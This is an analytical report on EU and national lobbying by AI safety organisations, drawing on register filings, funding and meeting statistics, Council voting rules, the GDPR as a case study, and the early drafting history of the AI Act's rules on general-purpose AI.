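The Future of Life Institute spent €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), which quotes the institute's statement in the EU register. The sum includes salaries and the fees of Dentons Global Advisors, a consultancy. The institute declared six people filling the equivalent of 3.25 full-time posts. An AI model checked these figures for the wiki, whose own text had five people and 2.5 posts. The figures are second-hand and are best confirmed in the register entry itself.

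In Germany the same organisation reported 0.00 posts and €0 for lobbying in 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), the institute's entry of 30 June 2026 in the register for lobbying the Bundestag and the federal government. Yet the institute states there that it seeks contact with politicians, above all members of the Bundestag, through occasional events and direct meetings, and it names three people who do this work. If the institute rounded to two decimal places, 0.00 means less than 0.005 of a post, or about one working day a year.

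The German zero and the €446,619 are not comparable because they are for different years. An older version of the German entry, Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2026) of 12 February, gives 0.08 posts and between €40,001 and €50,000 for 2024. In that year, the institute declared about forty times as much staff time in Brussels as in Berlin. This comparison is also imperfect, because the German register covers only attempts to influence German politics and uses bands of €10,000, while the EU figure is an exact sum declared voluntarily.

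The institute's German figures for 2024 include a post of 0.08, or about four weeks of one person's year. Four weeks' salary at a non-profit would fall far short of €40,000, so most of the money presumably went to consultants. The institute states that it lobbies partly through third parties.

One of those third parties, the consultancy FTI Consulting, declared a project for the institute on autonomous weapons in its own entry in August 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Einführung eines Abkommens über Autonomie in Waffensystemen* (2025). FTI had two consultants on the project, which involved following the German debate and arranging meetings and events with members of the Bundestag, ministry staff, campaign groups and think tanks.

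The €0 for 2025 is hard to reconcile with this. FTI may have charged nothing that year, the rules may have allowed the institute to leave the fee out, or the zero may be a mistake. A reader who looks only at the institute's own entry will miss two people who were arranging its meetings. Searching a register for consultancies that name an organisation as a client can reveal such people.

### KIRA, ControlAI and the British organisations

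KIRA, the German think tank, is far smaller than The Future Society but declares slightly more staff time. For 2025 it reported 2.25 full-time posts and lobbying costs of €110,001 to €120,000, or around €50,000 per post, according to Lobbyregister's *Kira* (2026). Its donations were between €170,001 and €180,000, less than a tenth of The Future Society's budget two years earlier, so budgets alone are a poor guide to how much policy work each does.

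KIRA named three donors: the GTR Foundation (€110,001 to €120,000), Reinhard Wiesemann (€30,001 to €40,000) and the Mercator Stiftung (€10,001 to €20,000). The German register also required it to list its policy projects and the papers it sent, with the dates and the ministries that received them. The entry also discloses that one of KIRA's three lobbyists had worked for a member of the Bundestag until December 2022. This is much better evidence of what an organisation wanted and whom it contacted than an EU entry usually provides.

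ControlAI's entry in the German lobby register lists 0.00 staff posts and €0 in spending for February to December 2025 (Lobbyregister, 2026). ControlAI only joined the register on 19 January 2026, so these figures cover the time before it registered and don't show what it has done in Berlin since. It declared a single large donor, Secure Future Research, which gave between €110,001 and €120,000. The entry gives a Washington address, so it probably covers an American legal entity, and the donation should not be taken for ControlAI's whole budget.

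GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience don't have to declare comparable figures in Britain, because the statutory register covers only consultants who lobby ministers or the most senior officials for paying clients, not an organisation's own staff. The two organisations' annual accounts can show how much money they have, but accounts don't normally separate spending on talking to officials from spending on research or teaching.

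| Organisation | Register and year | Full-time posts | Declared lobbying costs | Largest donor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | EU, 2023 | 2 | Not required | 38% of budget |
| Future of Life Institute | EU, 2024 | 3.25 | €446,619 | Over 99% of donations |
| Future of Life Institute | Germany, 2024 | 0.08 | €40,001–50,000 | Over 99% of donations |
| Future of Life Institute | Germany, 2025 | 0.00 | €0 | Over 99% of donations |
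| KIRA | Germany, 2025 | 2.25 | €110,001–120,000 | 61–71% of donations |
| ControlAI | Germany, February–December 2025 | 0.00 | €0 | At least 92% of donations |

For the last column, the figures for KIRA's and ControlAI's donations come from the German register, which gives amounts in bands. Their shares are therefore shown as the lowest and highest that the bands allow.

### Three ways to fund a think tank

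In the study for the French planning office, Blum distinguishes three funding models among Brussels think tanks. CEPS (€6.2 million a year) and the European Policy Centre (€5.7 million) depend heavily on the EU institutions, which often pay for specific projects. Bruegel, an economics institute (€7.8 million), gets 70% of its budget from members such as governments and companies, which pay fixed fees not tied to a project. A third group relies on one or two donors. Blum's examples include the Centre for Future Generations, which gets most of its money from two Dutch foundations, and MCC Brussels, which the Hungarian state funds entirely.

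Blum also ranks twenty think tanks by how diverse their funding is. The score is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the number of funders and one for the number of types of funder (such as governments, companies and foundations). Bruegel comes first with 60 funders of five types. Blum describes the calculation only in words, but this formula reproduces the published scores to within 0.001:

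score = ½ × [(funders − 1) / 59 + (types − 1) / 4]

The Centre for Future Generations has three funders of one type, so it scores ½ × (2/59 + 0) = 0.017 and comes 16th.

The score is a poor guide to independence because it ignores how much each funder gives. If Google gave the Centre for Future Generations €1,000, the centre would have four funders of two types, and its score would jump to 0.150, enough for 12th place. Few people would call it more independent of the AI industry as a result. The data also contain at least one oddity, listing Re-Imagine Europa with one funder of two types.

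Blum's argument about the risks of relying on one donor is stronger than the ranking. A donor that provides nearly all of an organisation's money can use that as leverage, and the organisation may collapse if the donor leaves. MCC Brussels faces this risk now because Hungary's new governing majority has signalled that it will cut funding for bodies close to the previous government. Large foundations can also cut their funding. The Open Society Foundations' spending in Europe and Central Asia was set to fall from $209 million in 2022 to $83 million in 2024.

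Blum thinks good research is most likely when funding is diverse, lasts several years or comes without conditions on its use. The Future of Life Institute's donations in 2025 came with few conditions but were not diverse. At least €38.46 million of the roughly €38.5 million it received was an unrestricted gift from the Lightcone Foundation.

New organisations can't easily copy Bruegel. Blum suspects that the best-known institutes attract many funders because they are well known, which would make it hard for newcomers to diversify their funding. AI safety think tanks also face the difficulty that some of the most willing funders are companies they want regulated. Google is the largest private donor to the think tanks in Blum's sample, at about €1 million a year, and Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon also give substantial amounts.

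### What industry spends

The digital industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, according to an estimate by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that the Centre for Future Generations cites. The centre compares this with the spending of the European AI & Society Fund, which it describes as the largest dedicated funder of work on technology governance in Europe. The fund has paid out €13.6 million since 2020, including around €4 million in 2025. The industry's yearly lobbying spending is about 38 times the fund's 2025 total.

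This comparison exaggerates a real gap. The €151 million covers the digital industry's EU lobbying on privacy, competition, online platforms and other matters besides AI, while the fund is only one donor. The Future Society's five named donors gave it almost half as much in 2023 as the fund spends in a year, and the fund was not among them. The Future of Life Institute received more than nine times the fund's annual spending in 2025, although it works worldwide and only part of that money reaches Brussels. The centre also has an interest in the comparison, since it argues that funders should give more to organisations like itself.

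LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) gives a lower figure for the technology industry, €73 million a year, mostly because it counts only the 23 companies and associations that declare at least €1 million each. Their spending has grown by 57.8% since 2020. Meta declares more than €10 million, Amazon €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Microsoft's spending alone is more than three times The Future Society's entire budget for 2023.

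Industry figures are also self-declared, and the register has too few staff to check what organisations enter. LobbyControl suspects some large lobbies of reporting too little. It also found that the sums in at least 16 of the 189 entries declaring €1 million or more seemed implausibly high. It wants a legally binding register with real penalties for false data.

### Who gets the meetings

Business gets most of the meetings on AI, as it does on other subjects. The counts differ in whom and what they cover:

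| Count | Period | Business | Civil society or NGOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate Europe Observatory: 97 meetings of senior Commission officials on AI | 2023, published in November | 87% | 12% |
| Corporate Europe Observatory: meetings of senior Commission officials on AI | 2023, published in March 2024 | 78% | Not stated |
| Corporate Europe Observatory: 277 meetings of members of Parliament on AI | 2023, to 12 October | 67% | About 10% |
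| LobbyControl, citing Table.Media: commissioners' cabinets, all subjects | 2025 | 69% | 16% |
| Kergueno: 27,523 Commission meetings, all subjects | December 2024 to April 2026 | Not stated | 16% |

The top row comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, which counted 84 meetings with industry and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics. The business share is therefore 86.6%, often quoted as 86%. A few months later Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put the share of "corporate interests" in 2023 at 78%, without giving the number of meetings or explaining the change.

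The most likely reason for the difference is that the earlier count was published before the end of 2023, during the final negotiations, and so missed later meetings. About 30 more meetings, split evenly between business and everyone else, would have lowered the business share from 86.6% to 78%. The Future Society's two meetings in late November may have been among them. Corporate Europe Observatory may also have classified organisations differently in the second count. Until it publishes the data behind the lower figure, it is safest to say that business had about four-fifths of the senior Commission meetings on AI that year, or somewhat more.

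In Parliament, industry's share of meetings on AI rose from 56% in 2019–2022 to 67% in 2023. Of the 277 meetings in 2023, 225 took place before Parliament voted on its position in June, while members could still change the text. March was the busiest month, with 67 meetings. The meeting counts are too low because only members in key positions had to publish their meetings at that time.

All members and their assistants now have to publish their meetings. But only slightly more than half of the members consistently use organisations' official names from the register, so Kergueno could not work out which kinds of group had the 63,518 meetings logged since June 2024. The new rules also make comparisons over time misleading. The Commission has logged more meetings since December 2024 than in the previous five-year term, mostly because many more officials now have to log them.

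NGOs make up 27% of the organisations in the EU register but took part in only 16% of the Commission meetings that Kergueno counted. Access is also very uneven within each group, with 500 organisations accounting for 47% of all meetings. Of the 100 organisations with the most access, 84 represent corporate interests. AI safety organisations are hard to place in these categories, since The Future Society registered as an NGO although the register has a separate category for think tanks.

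An organisation can be heard even with a small share of the meetings. Google had ten meetings on AI with commissioners and their cabinets in 2023, according to *Byte by byte*. The Future Society had three that year with a tiny fraction of the money. A large company gains more from how often officials ask for its view. The Commission held five "reality check" workshops while preparing the package that included the AI Omnibus. According to LobbyControl, 114 of the 138 participants were companies and nine were civil society organisations.

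### The dispute over wealthy donors

Critics of AI safety organisations worry that a few rich people decide which dangers Brussels discusses. Politico reported this concern about the Future of Life Institute during the negotiations on the AI Act. NEWS.am, an Armenian news site, summarised Politico's report, describing the institute as a lobbying group backed by Elon Musk and linked to a controversial ideology popular among technology billionaires. Some people feared that the institute's concern with unlikely threats would distract from more pressing problems.

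The registers confirm that the institute's money comes mostly from one donor, but that donor is the Lightcone Foundation, not Musk. All other donors together gave less than €40,000 in 2025 and less than €100,000 in 2024, so Musk cannot have been an important direct donor in either year, whatever he gave before. This hardly affects the critics' argument, since depending on one foundation is no less worrying than depending on a billionaire.

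On the *About us* page of its AI Act website, the Future of Life Institute calls itself an independent non-profit that works to reduce large-scale, extreme risks. The Future Society declared in the EU register that it represents only its own interests. These statements don't establish independence, because an organisation controlled by a donor would make them too.

The evidence is better on the narrower charge that such groups serve the technology industry's interests. According to NEWS.am's summary, Google and Microsoft lost arguments to the institute, despite its ties to Silicon Valley. A front for those companies would not have sought that outcome. But the institute acknowledges that it works closely with leading AI developers when it prepares its positions, so critics have some reason to keep asking whether it serves the industry.

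The broader worry is that donors can set the agenda without giving any orders. Blum points out that researchers often choose their own projects and then look for a foundation to pay for them. But if more grants are available for one subject, more researchers will work on it. A foundation concerned about extreme risks can therefore increase the number of people who write about them without changing anyone's mind, and officials in Brussels will hear about those risks more often. Google and the foundations that fund work on discrimination or surveillance can influence the agenda in the same way.

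This seems to me the most plausible version of the criticism, and an unrestricted gift does not answer it.

The donor chose the Future of Life Institute for its existing goals. To find out whether money also changes positions, a researcher could compare an organisation's positions before and after a large grant, or look for cases in which it took a position its main donor disliked. The registers list the names, sums and years for such a comparison.

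Staff at the Centre for Future Generations argue that too few funders support independent work on technology policy, and that most organisations have had to specialise in one technology or one tradition because nobody paid them to do more. Having more funders would make each one less powerful, but it would change the agenda little if they all shared the same concerns.

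## Choosing between Brussels and a national capital

Teams as small as those of The Future Society and KIRA cannot follow a law in Brussels and in 27 capitals at once, so they have to choose where to spend their time. Six questions help:

- Who has the legal power? Only the EU institutions can change the AI Act. A government can set up an AI security institute without asking anyone else, as Britain's did.
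- What stage has the law reached? The Commission matters most before it publishes a proposal, and Parliament and the governments matter most afterwards.
- Who can block it? Stopping a change takes fewer allies than making one, and in the Council a handful of governments may be enough.
- What language and local standing does the work require? Much of Brussels works in English. A ministry in Warsaw or Rome works in its own language, and its officials will want to know whom a visitor speaks for in their country.
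- What does it cost? A permanent office in Brussels is expensive and requires EU specialists, as Ruohonen (2019), in *David and Goliath*, notes. Work in one capital is usually cheaper, but it reaches only one of 27 governments.
- How long will a success last? An EU regulation binds every member state, and only another EU law can change it. A national budget line can disappear with the next government. But EU rules are not permanent either, as the AI Omnibus showed.

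If only Brussels or only the national government has the power to decide, a think tank should lobby there. Both matter for EU laws, because national ministers vote on them, and the best place to lobby can change as a law progresses. Suppose a Polish think tank wants a future EU law to make AI companies report serious incidents within 24 hours. It should first talk to the Commission officials drafting the proposal. If they propose 72 hours, it can ask a member of Parliament to table an amendment and the ministry in Warsaw to seek the same change in the Council. If Parliament then adopts 24 hours but most governments resist, the think tank's time is better spent in those governments' capitals.

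Some organisations avoid the choice by having several offices. The Jacques Delors Institute works in Paris, Berlin and Brussels. Blum lists four German political foundations with branches in Brussels, including the Konrad Adenauer and Friedrich Ebert foundations. France has no comparable network, which Blum thinks weakens its influence on European debates. A small think tank can get some of the same reach through a partner in the other city.

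### What officials and legislators need from outsiders

Officials are more willing to meet outsiders who offer something the officials lack. *A Comparative Study of Business Lobbying in the European Parliament* (Bouwen, 2002) distinguishes three such things: technical expertise, information about what a whole sector needs across Europe, and information about what it needs in one country. Bouwen developed this theory from 63 interviews with financial companies, officials and politicians, then tested it with another 63 in the three EU institutions.

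In Bouwen's account, the Commission needs expertise above all, because it has to write detailed proposals with few staff. It has little use for information about national interests at first, since most governments don't yet know what they want. It may need to know a particular country's interests later, when it is looking for a compromise. Parliament receives a finished draft and has to judge it from a European point of view, although members also want to know how it would affect their own voters. In the Council, each government needs to work out its national interest.

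Bouwen therefore expected large companies to have the best access to the Commission, European associations to Parliament, and national associations to the Council. His scheme doesn't include AI safety think tanks, which offer expertise as companies do but represent no industry. By the same logic, they should find the Commission easiest to approach and the Council hardest. The theory concerns access, which Bouwen treats as necessary for influence but distinct from it.

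Parliament probably has more use for technical help than Bouwen's ranking implies. LobbyPlag, a project that compared lobby papers with amendments to the EU's data protection law, found that members had copied wording from Amazon, eBay, the American Chamber of Commerce and privacy groups. *The Politics of Datafication* (Hildén 2019) concludes that members depend on lobbyists' expertise. A good submission to a member's office therefore includes an amendment that fits the text of the law and a short argument the member can use in committee.

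Officials in a national ministry write instructions for the country's negotiators and usually have to agree on them with other ministries. They need to know what a rule would mean for domestic companies and public authorities, what it would cost, whether it conflicts with national law and which other governments might support a change. A two-page brief in the national language, with the exact wording the government should ask for, will usually be more useful to them than a long report on AI risk.

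### The Council's voting rule

To adopt a law the Commission proposed, the Council of the European Union normally needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council's *Qualified majority* states that about 80% of EU legislation passes this way.

Four or more states can block a law if together they have more than 35% of the EU's population. If only three states oppose it, the law passes however large they are. Any 13 states can also block a law, because it needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27. An abstention counts as a vote against, so a government can help to block a law without openly opposing it.

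The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives the population figures for 2026. Germany has 18.47% of the EU's population, France 15.18% and Italy 13.19%. These three states, which took a joint position on general-purpose AI in late 2023, together have 46.84%. That is far more than the 35% needed to block a law, but blocking also takes four states. If the other 24 states vote in favour, the law passes, even though their governments represent only 53% of the population.

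Any fourth state would do, even Malta with 0.13%. The table shows the outcome for different groups of opponents if every other state votes in favour.

| States that vote against or abstain | Number | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 3 | 46.8% | Adopted |
| France, Germany, Italy, Malta | 4 | 47.0% | Blocked |
| France, Germany, Malta | 3 | 33.8% | Adopted |
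| France, Germany, Italy, Malta, Estonia | 5 | 47.3% | Blocked |
| France, Germany, Italy, Estonia | 4 | 47.1% | Blocked |
| France, Germany, Malta, Estonia | 4 | 34.1% | Adopted |
| The 13 smallest states | 13 | 9.6% | Blocked |

### Why holding out can work without a vote

A group of governments that is one state short of a blocking minority can still get concessions. The Council presidency asks governments for their positions before it seeks a decision, but it rarely knows for certain that no fourth government will join the opponents or abstain. It also has to negotiate with Parliament afterwards, which is harder if it might lose its majority in the Council. Offering the opponents a change in the text is often safer than finding out whether they can block it, especially when a deadline is close.

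States that oppose a law can also have the vote postponed while the Council looks for a solution, according to CVCE, an online archive on European integration. To do this, they need at least 55% of the population or of the number of states required to block the law. Blocking requires 35% of the EU's population, so the population threshold for a delay is about 19.3%. Germany is just short of that on its own, but Germany and Austria together have 20.5%. The Council can still outvote them after the delay.

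The data protection law shows how governments accommodate each other. In June 2015, all of them except Austria and Slovakia accepted the Council's text. By then it left a great deal to national governments, and European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, counted 48 exceptions for member states. Nearly all governments accepted the text probably partly because those with objections had been given an exception.

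An advocate therefore needs to know how much a government cares about a rule, as well as which side it is on. A government that mildly prefers the rule may give it up in exchange for something else. One that will insist on it can help more than several that support it only mildly.

### A small state and a large one

Estonia and Germany each count as one state towards the 15 needed for a qualified majority in the Council, although Germany has about 61 times as many people. If 14 states with enough population between them support a law, either country's vote would complete the majority.

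In the blocking examples above, small states are useful but easy to replace. When Malta is the only partner of the three large states, the law passes if Malta changes its mind. Once Estonia has joined, Malta can leave without changing the result. But if any of the three large states leaves the group of five, the remaining four have less than 35% of the population. Persuading a large state is therefore a safer way to build or break a blocking minority, though a small state can be decisive when the numbers are close.

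A large state is usually harder to persuade because more ministries and companies take an interest. In a small state, one or two officials may be responsible for the whole law, so a good memo has a better chance of reaching the person who writes the national position, though those officials may also be too busy to take up a new idea. Each state also holds the Council presidency in turn, and for those six months a small state's ministry has far more influence over the text than the state's votes alone would give it.

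Small states can also attract heavy lobbying. Ireland has 1.2% of the EU's population but is home to the European headquarters of several American technology companies. Hildén cites press reports of a very close relationship between Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior Facebook executive, and the Irish prime minister, Enda Kenny, during the data protection negotiations. A think tank that goes to Dublin because it is a small capital may find much larger organisations already lobbying there.

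### Do groups go where they expect to win?

Political scientists call it venue shopping when interest groups take an issue to the institution or level of government they expect to favour them. On this view, a company losing in the European Parliament would turn to national ministries, and a campaigner whose national government is unsympathetic would turn to Brussels.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the Commission proposed in 2012 and the EU adopted in 2016, is a good test case for the idea. Companies and privacy groups lobbied hard over it, and many of their papers became public. Hildén compared these papers with successive versions of the law. Business dominated the early consultations, but the Commission's proposal was closer to what civil society wanted. Many members of Parliament were receptive to business until Edward Snowden's revelations about American mass surveillance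 in 2013 made privacy a wide public concern. The revelations had much less effect on the Council, whose text was mostly in line with business interests.

Hildén traced several demands through the four versions:

| Demand | Who made it | Commission | Parliament | Council | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties that depend on the level of risk | American Chamber of Commerce, privacy officers' forum | No | No | Yes | Yes |
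| "Unambiguous" instead of "explicit" consent | Microsoft, market researchers | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate category for pseudonymous data | Software companies, Yahoo | No | Yes | No | No |
| A say for employees over workplace data | Trade unions | No | Yes | No | No, but states may allow it |
| "Reasonable expectations" test for reusing data | Microsoft | No | Yes | No | In a recital only |
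| Privacy by default | Consumer groups, data protection authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Parliament and the Council disagreed on five of these six demands, and the Council got its way on four. The fifth ended up only in a recital, a paragraph that helps people interpret a law but cannot add new rules. Six demands are a small sample, but Hildén finds that across the whole law, the Council's version usually prevailed where the two institutions had proposed different amendments.

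The best evidence that business also lobbied in the capitals comes from the Netherlands. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, used freedom of information requests to obtain lobby letters to the government. The employers' organisation VNO-NCW had sent the most messages, and the government's position had much in common with the letters. But Bits of Freedom conceded that officials might have made up their minds before the letters arrived.

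The case only partly supports venue shopping. Business lobbied at least one government at home and did well in the Council, but it also lobbied the Commission and Parliament, so there is little sign that it had to choose. In June 2019 Ruohonen found 616 companies and business associations in the EU register with a declared interest in privacy or data protection, compared with 166 non-governmental organisations. The average business lobby had only slightly more money and staff than the average non-governmental organisation, but business had far more in total. A side with that many organisations can be present in Brussels and in many capitals at the same time, so choosing a level is mostly a problem for the smaller side.

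Governments wanted to protect their own uses of personal data, such as public administration and law enforcement, and this, as well as lobbying, may have shaped the Council's text. In a thesis on the same law, Janciute likewise finds that member states' concern for their own powers limited how far it could unify the rules.

Some businesses did better than others. Global technology companies wanted one set of rules for the whole EU, and the national exceptions largely prevented this. Hildén judges that national publishers and direct marketing companies gained the most from the Council's text. *Choosing lobbying sides* (2018) also finds that companies divided by sector, and that finance and retail had particular reasons to lobby against the law.

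Privacy groups had their best results in Parliament once the public was paying attention, but the Council then undid part of what they had won. Hildén thinks that European non-governmental organisations without a strong presence in the member states were at a disadvantage compared with large national companies. AI safety think tanks could easily have the same problem. If the remaining opposition is in three or four governments, another meeting with a sympathetic rapporteur will not do much good.

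### Common mistakes

Many organisations arrive after governments have fixed their positions, and newcomers often hear about a law only when the trilogues make the news. In the more than three years between the Commission's data protection proposal and the Council's agreed text, officials from the member states argued over the details of almost every article. A ministry can fairly easily adopt a suggestion while it is writing its comments. Once its minister has agreed to the Council's text, the government would have to reopen a bargain with 26 others to adopt the same suggestion.

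Another mistake is to send a ministry the same paper that worked in Brussels. Arguments about a single market or European leadership in AI may appeal to the Commission, but they don't help an official in Prague decide what her government should want. If the paper is about a rule on testing AI models, the Czech version should explain which Czech companies would have to pay for the tests, which would benefit from safer models, and whether any Czech authority has the staff to use the results. If the rule would affect almost no Czech companies, the paper should say so, because the government then has little to lose by supporting it.

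Advocates also have to find the right ministry within each government, because it varies by country. On the data protection law, the justice ministry represented France, the interior ministry represented Germany, and the ministry for administration and digital affairs represented Poland. An organisation that had written only to justice ministers would have missed the responsible ministry in Germany and Poland, two of the largest member states. A minister's party can also be a poor guide to their position. Social democrats in Parliament generally favoured stronger data protection, but the Swedish and Czech social democratic ministers were closer to the centre-right's position.

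Before its first meeting, an organisation should find out which ministry leads on the law, which others must agree and who decides if they can't. An economy ministry that worries about costs can undo months of work with a digital ministry, so it is better to meet both while the instructions are still in draft. The organisation can also approach national parties, which Ruohonen notes are still lobbied by interest groups on EU matters.

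## Getting general-purpose AI into the AI Act, 2021 to mid-2023

The Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated AI systems by their intended purpose, so a company that built a model for no particular purpose had hardly any duties, even if hundreds of other companies built products on the model. According to Council minutes quoted in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, the Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated."

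Two years later, Parliament voted to give the developers of such models their own duties. Most of the drafts in between are now public, so readers can see when each part of the rule appeared and who had already asked for it.

### The first requests, summer 2021

The Future of Life Institute published its first position paper on the Act on 4 August 2021, according to its web page for the *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021). In the paper, Brakel (2021), who ran the institute's European policy work, predicted that future systems would be "even more generalised than GPT-3", OpenAI's 2020 language model. He wanted providers to assess all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, not only the purposes they had stated.

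The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (2021) gives the example of an AI system that the proposed AI Act would regulate when it assessed students' performance, but not when it made biased recommendations in teaching materials. Addressing this was one of the institute's ten recommendations. Its other top recommendations included a wider ban on manipulation that would cover addictive advertising technology.

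Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk replied to the same consultation on 10 August with *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). They told the Commission that its way of identifying high-risk systems "may also need to adapt over time", as quoted in a reader's notes on the submission.

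That August, more than 100 academics at Stanford University issued their own warning that nobody clearly understood how "foundation models" work or when they fail. They used the term for models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks.

### The Council names general-purpose AI and excludes it

Slovenia held the Council presidency in the second half of 2021 and drafted the first compromise text. According to the covering note, 18 governments had sent written comments. The text of 29 November 2021 added Article 52a on general-purpose AI and a recital, which Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces. Under that recital, general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", so putting one on the market should not "trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. The duties fell on whoever used the system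 for a regulated purpose or built it into a product with such a purpose.

So the first Council text to mention general-purpose AI excluded its developers. The covering note does not identify who asked for the article. If that summer's submissions helped raise the subject, the immediate result was the opposite of what the Future of Life Institute wanted. Still, an explicit exclusion is easier to campaign against than an omission, because critics can propose changes to a specific paragraph.

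The institute was by then "lobbying MEPs and officials" about foundation models, according to Science|Business' *New type of powerful artificial intelligence could make EU's new law obsolete*. It had recently opened a Brussels branch and wanted the Act to classify foundation models as high-risk from the start. Jared Brown, one of its directors, objected that the Slovenian text would let a developer avoid the law by declaring no purpose, and would shift the work of complying from large American and Chinese companies to the European start-ups that used their models.

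A Commission spokesman replied that the Act scrutinised the use of AI rather than "the technology as such". The technology behind a high-risk use would come under scrutiny too, and the Commission could add new uses to the high-risk list. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford's new centre on foundation models, raised the more serious objection that nobody yet knew how to evaluate these models in the abstract, whereas a regulator could judge a particular self-driving car. He thought it sensible to start with applications and revisit the question as the field developed.

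The best-documented contact with legislators was a public hearing of two Parliament committees on 21 March 2022, which Science|Business covered in *EU Artificial Intelligence Act not futureproof, experts warn MEPs* (2022). Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute compared European companies to an aircraft maker that has to install an engine it may not inspect and is solely liable when the plane crashes. Stuart Russell argued that developers should test their models for accuracy and fairness, because they have the data and design information that their customers lack. Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, said the lack of an intended purpose was no obstacle to regulation, because EU law already lets legislators regulate a product's "reasonably foreseeable use".

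### France reverses the text

France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian approach on 13 May. Its draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), removed Article 52a and added three articles, 4a to 4c, that placed duties on developers. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) had already set out draft articles with the same three numbers. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022) dates that paper to 1 May.

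| | Slovenian text, November 2021 | Future of Life Institute, May 2022 | French text, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems with duties | None merely for being general-purpose | All general-purpose systems | Those that may serve as high-risk systems or as parts of them |
| Basis of the definition | What the system can do | What the system can do | What the provider intends it to do |
| Main requirements | None | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full; other high-risk requirements as far as possible | Risk management, data quality, documentation, information for users, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
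| Who checks compliance | No check | The provider, with an outside body | The provider alone |
| Exceptions | Not needed | None | Providers that exclude all high-risk uses in good faith; small and medium-sized companies |

The institute was following the French presidency's numbering, since its own paper mentioned that the presidency was considering moving the article to 4a. The matching numbers are therefore not good evidence of influence. Both definitions also take their list of image and speech recognition, audio and video generation, pattern detection, question answering and translation from the Slovenian recital.

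The French text usually didn't follow the institute's own ideas. The institute wanted an outside body to take part in the checks and allowed no exceptions, whereas the French text let developers check themselves. It also exempted developers from the new requirements if their instructions ruled out high-risk uses, unless they had good reason to expect misuse.

The argument for the change fits the advocates' case better. The presidency wanted to balance duties between developers of general-purpose systems and the companies that use them for high-risk purposes. Tegmark, Russell and Brown had publicly asked for this over the previous six months. But the institute credited ALLAI with much of the argument. It also reported that several governments had sent suggestions on the article and that Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in Parliament, had proposed a similar definition in a draft opinion.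 Any of them could have persuaded the presidency, or its officials could have reached the same conclusion from the Slovenian text.

Governments discussed the draft four days later, on 17 May, as reported in Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The minutes that Schyns obtained show that some governments welcomed the new articles, while others wanted general-purpose AI to stay outside the regulation. The Commission had changed its mind and now supported a definition.

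In June, digital rights advocate Kris Shrishak and AI safety advocate Risto Uuk argued in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022) that excluding general-purpose systems endangered both fundamental rights and safety. Shrishak worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and Uuk for the Future of Life Institute.

### What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI asked for

The largest developers wanted the companies that adapted their models to be responsible for complying with the Act. Marian Croak, a Google vice-president, took this position at a Politico event in April 2022, before the French text came out. Google sponsored the session, and two of Parliament's negotiators on the Act were on the programme.

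Schyns found that Google had sent the Commission a paper, dated 11 July 2022, arguing that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the rules for high-risk systems would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Google also complained that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden" to developers. In an open letter to the Czech presidency, which followed the French one, Microsoft saw "no need" for a section on general-purpose AI. It argued that a developer that did not know how customers would use its tool could not meet requirements written for particular uses. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, OpenAI also told the EU to regulate applications rather than the technology, shortly before it released ChatGPT.

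Microsoft's argument is a good one for dividing the duties between developers and their customers, but a much weaker one for giving developers none. A developer can test whether a model gives accurate answers or resists attack, but it can't plan human supervision for a hospital it knows nothing about. The French text partly allowed for this by leaving the Act's articles on human oversight and record-keeping out of its list of requirements.

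Trade associations joined in during September, when BSA, a software association that Microsoft helped to create, circulated a letter, *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, urging the EU to reject the new proposals. Its signatories included digital industry associations from France, Lithuania and Greece, and the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic, whose government was chairing the Council at the time. The same month, the American government told the Czech presidency in a paper that applying risk-management duties to all developers would be "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible". This is close to Google's wording of July, though both may have been using a common industry argument.

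Both sides claimed to be protecting small companies. BSA warned that start-ups would lose access to AI tools or face requirements they could not meet. Mozilla (2022), in a brief with the date 24 November in its file name, argued that smaller companies would bear the burden if the law exempted the original developers.

Groups representing small companies disagreed over the BSA letter. Sebastiano Toffaletti of the European Digital SME Alliance said that large technology companies had asked some of the alliance's members to sign it, and that the alliance had advised against it. Allied for Startups signed the letter. Its sponsors include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Meta, although it says that they have no vote and that it consults its start-up members on every position.

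### The Council leaves the details to the Commission

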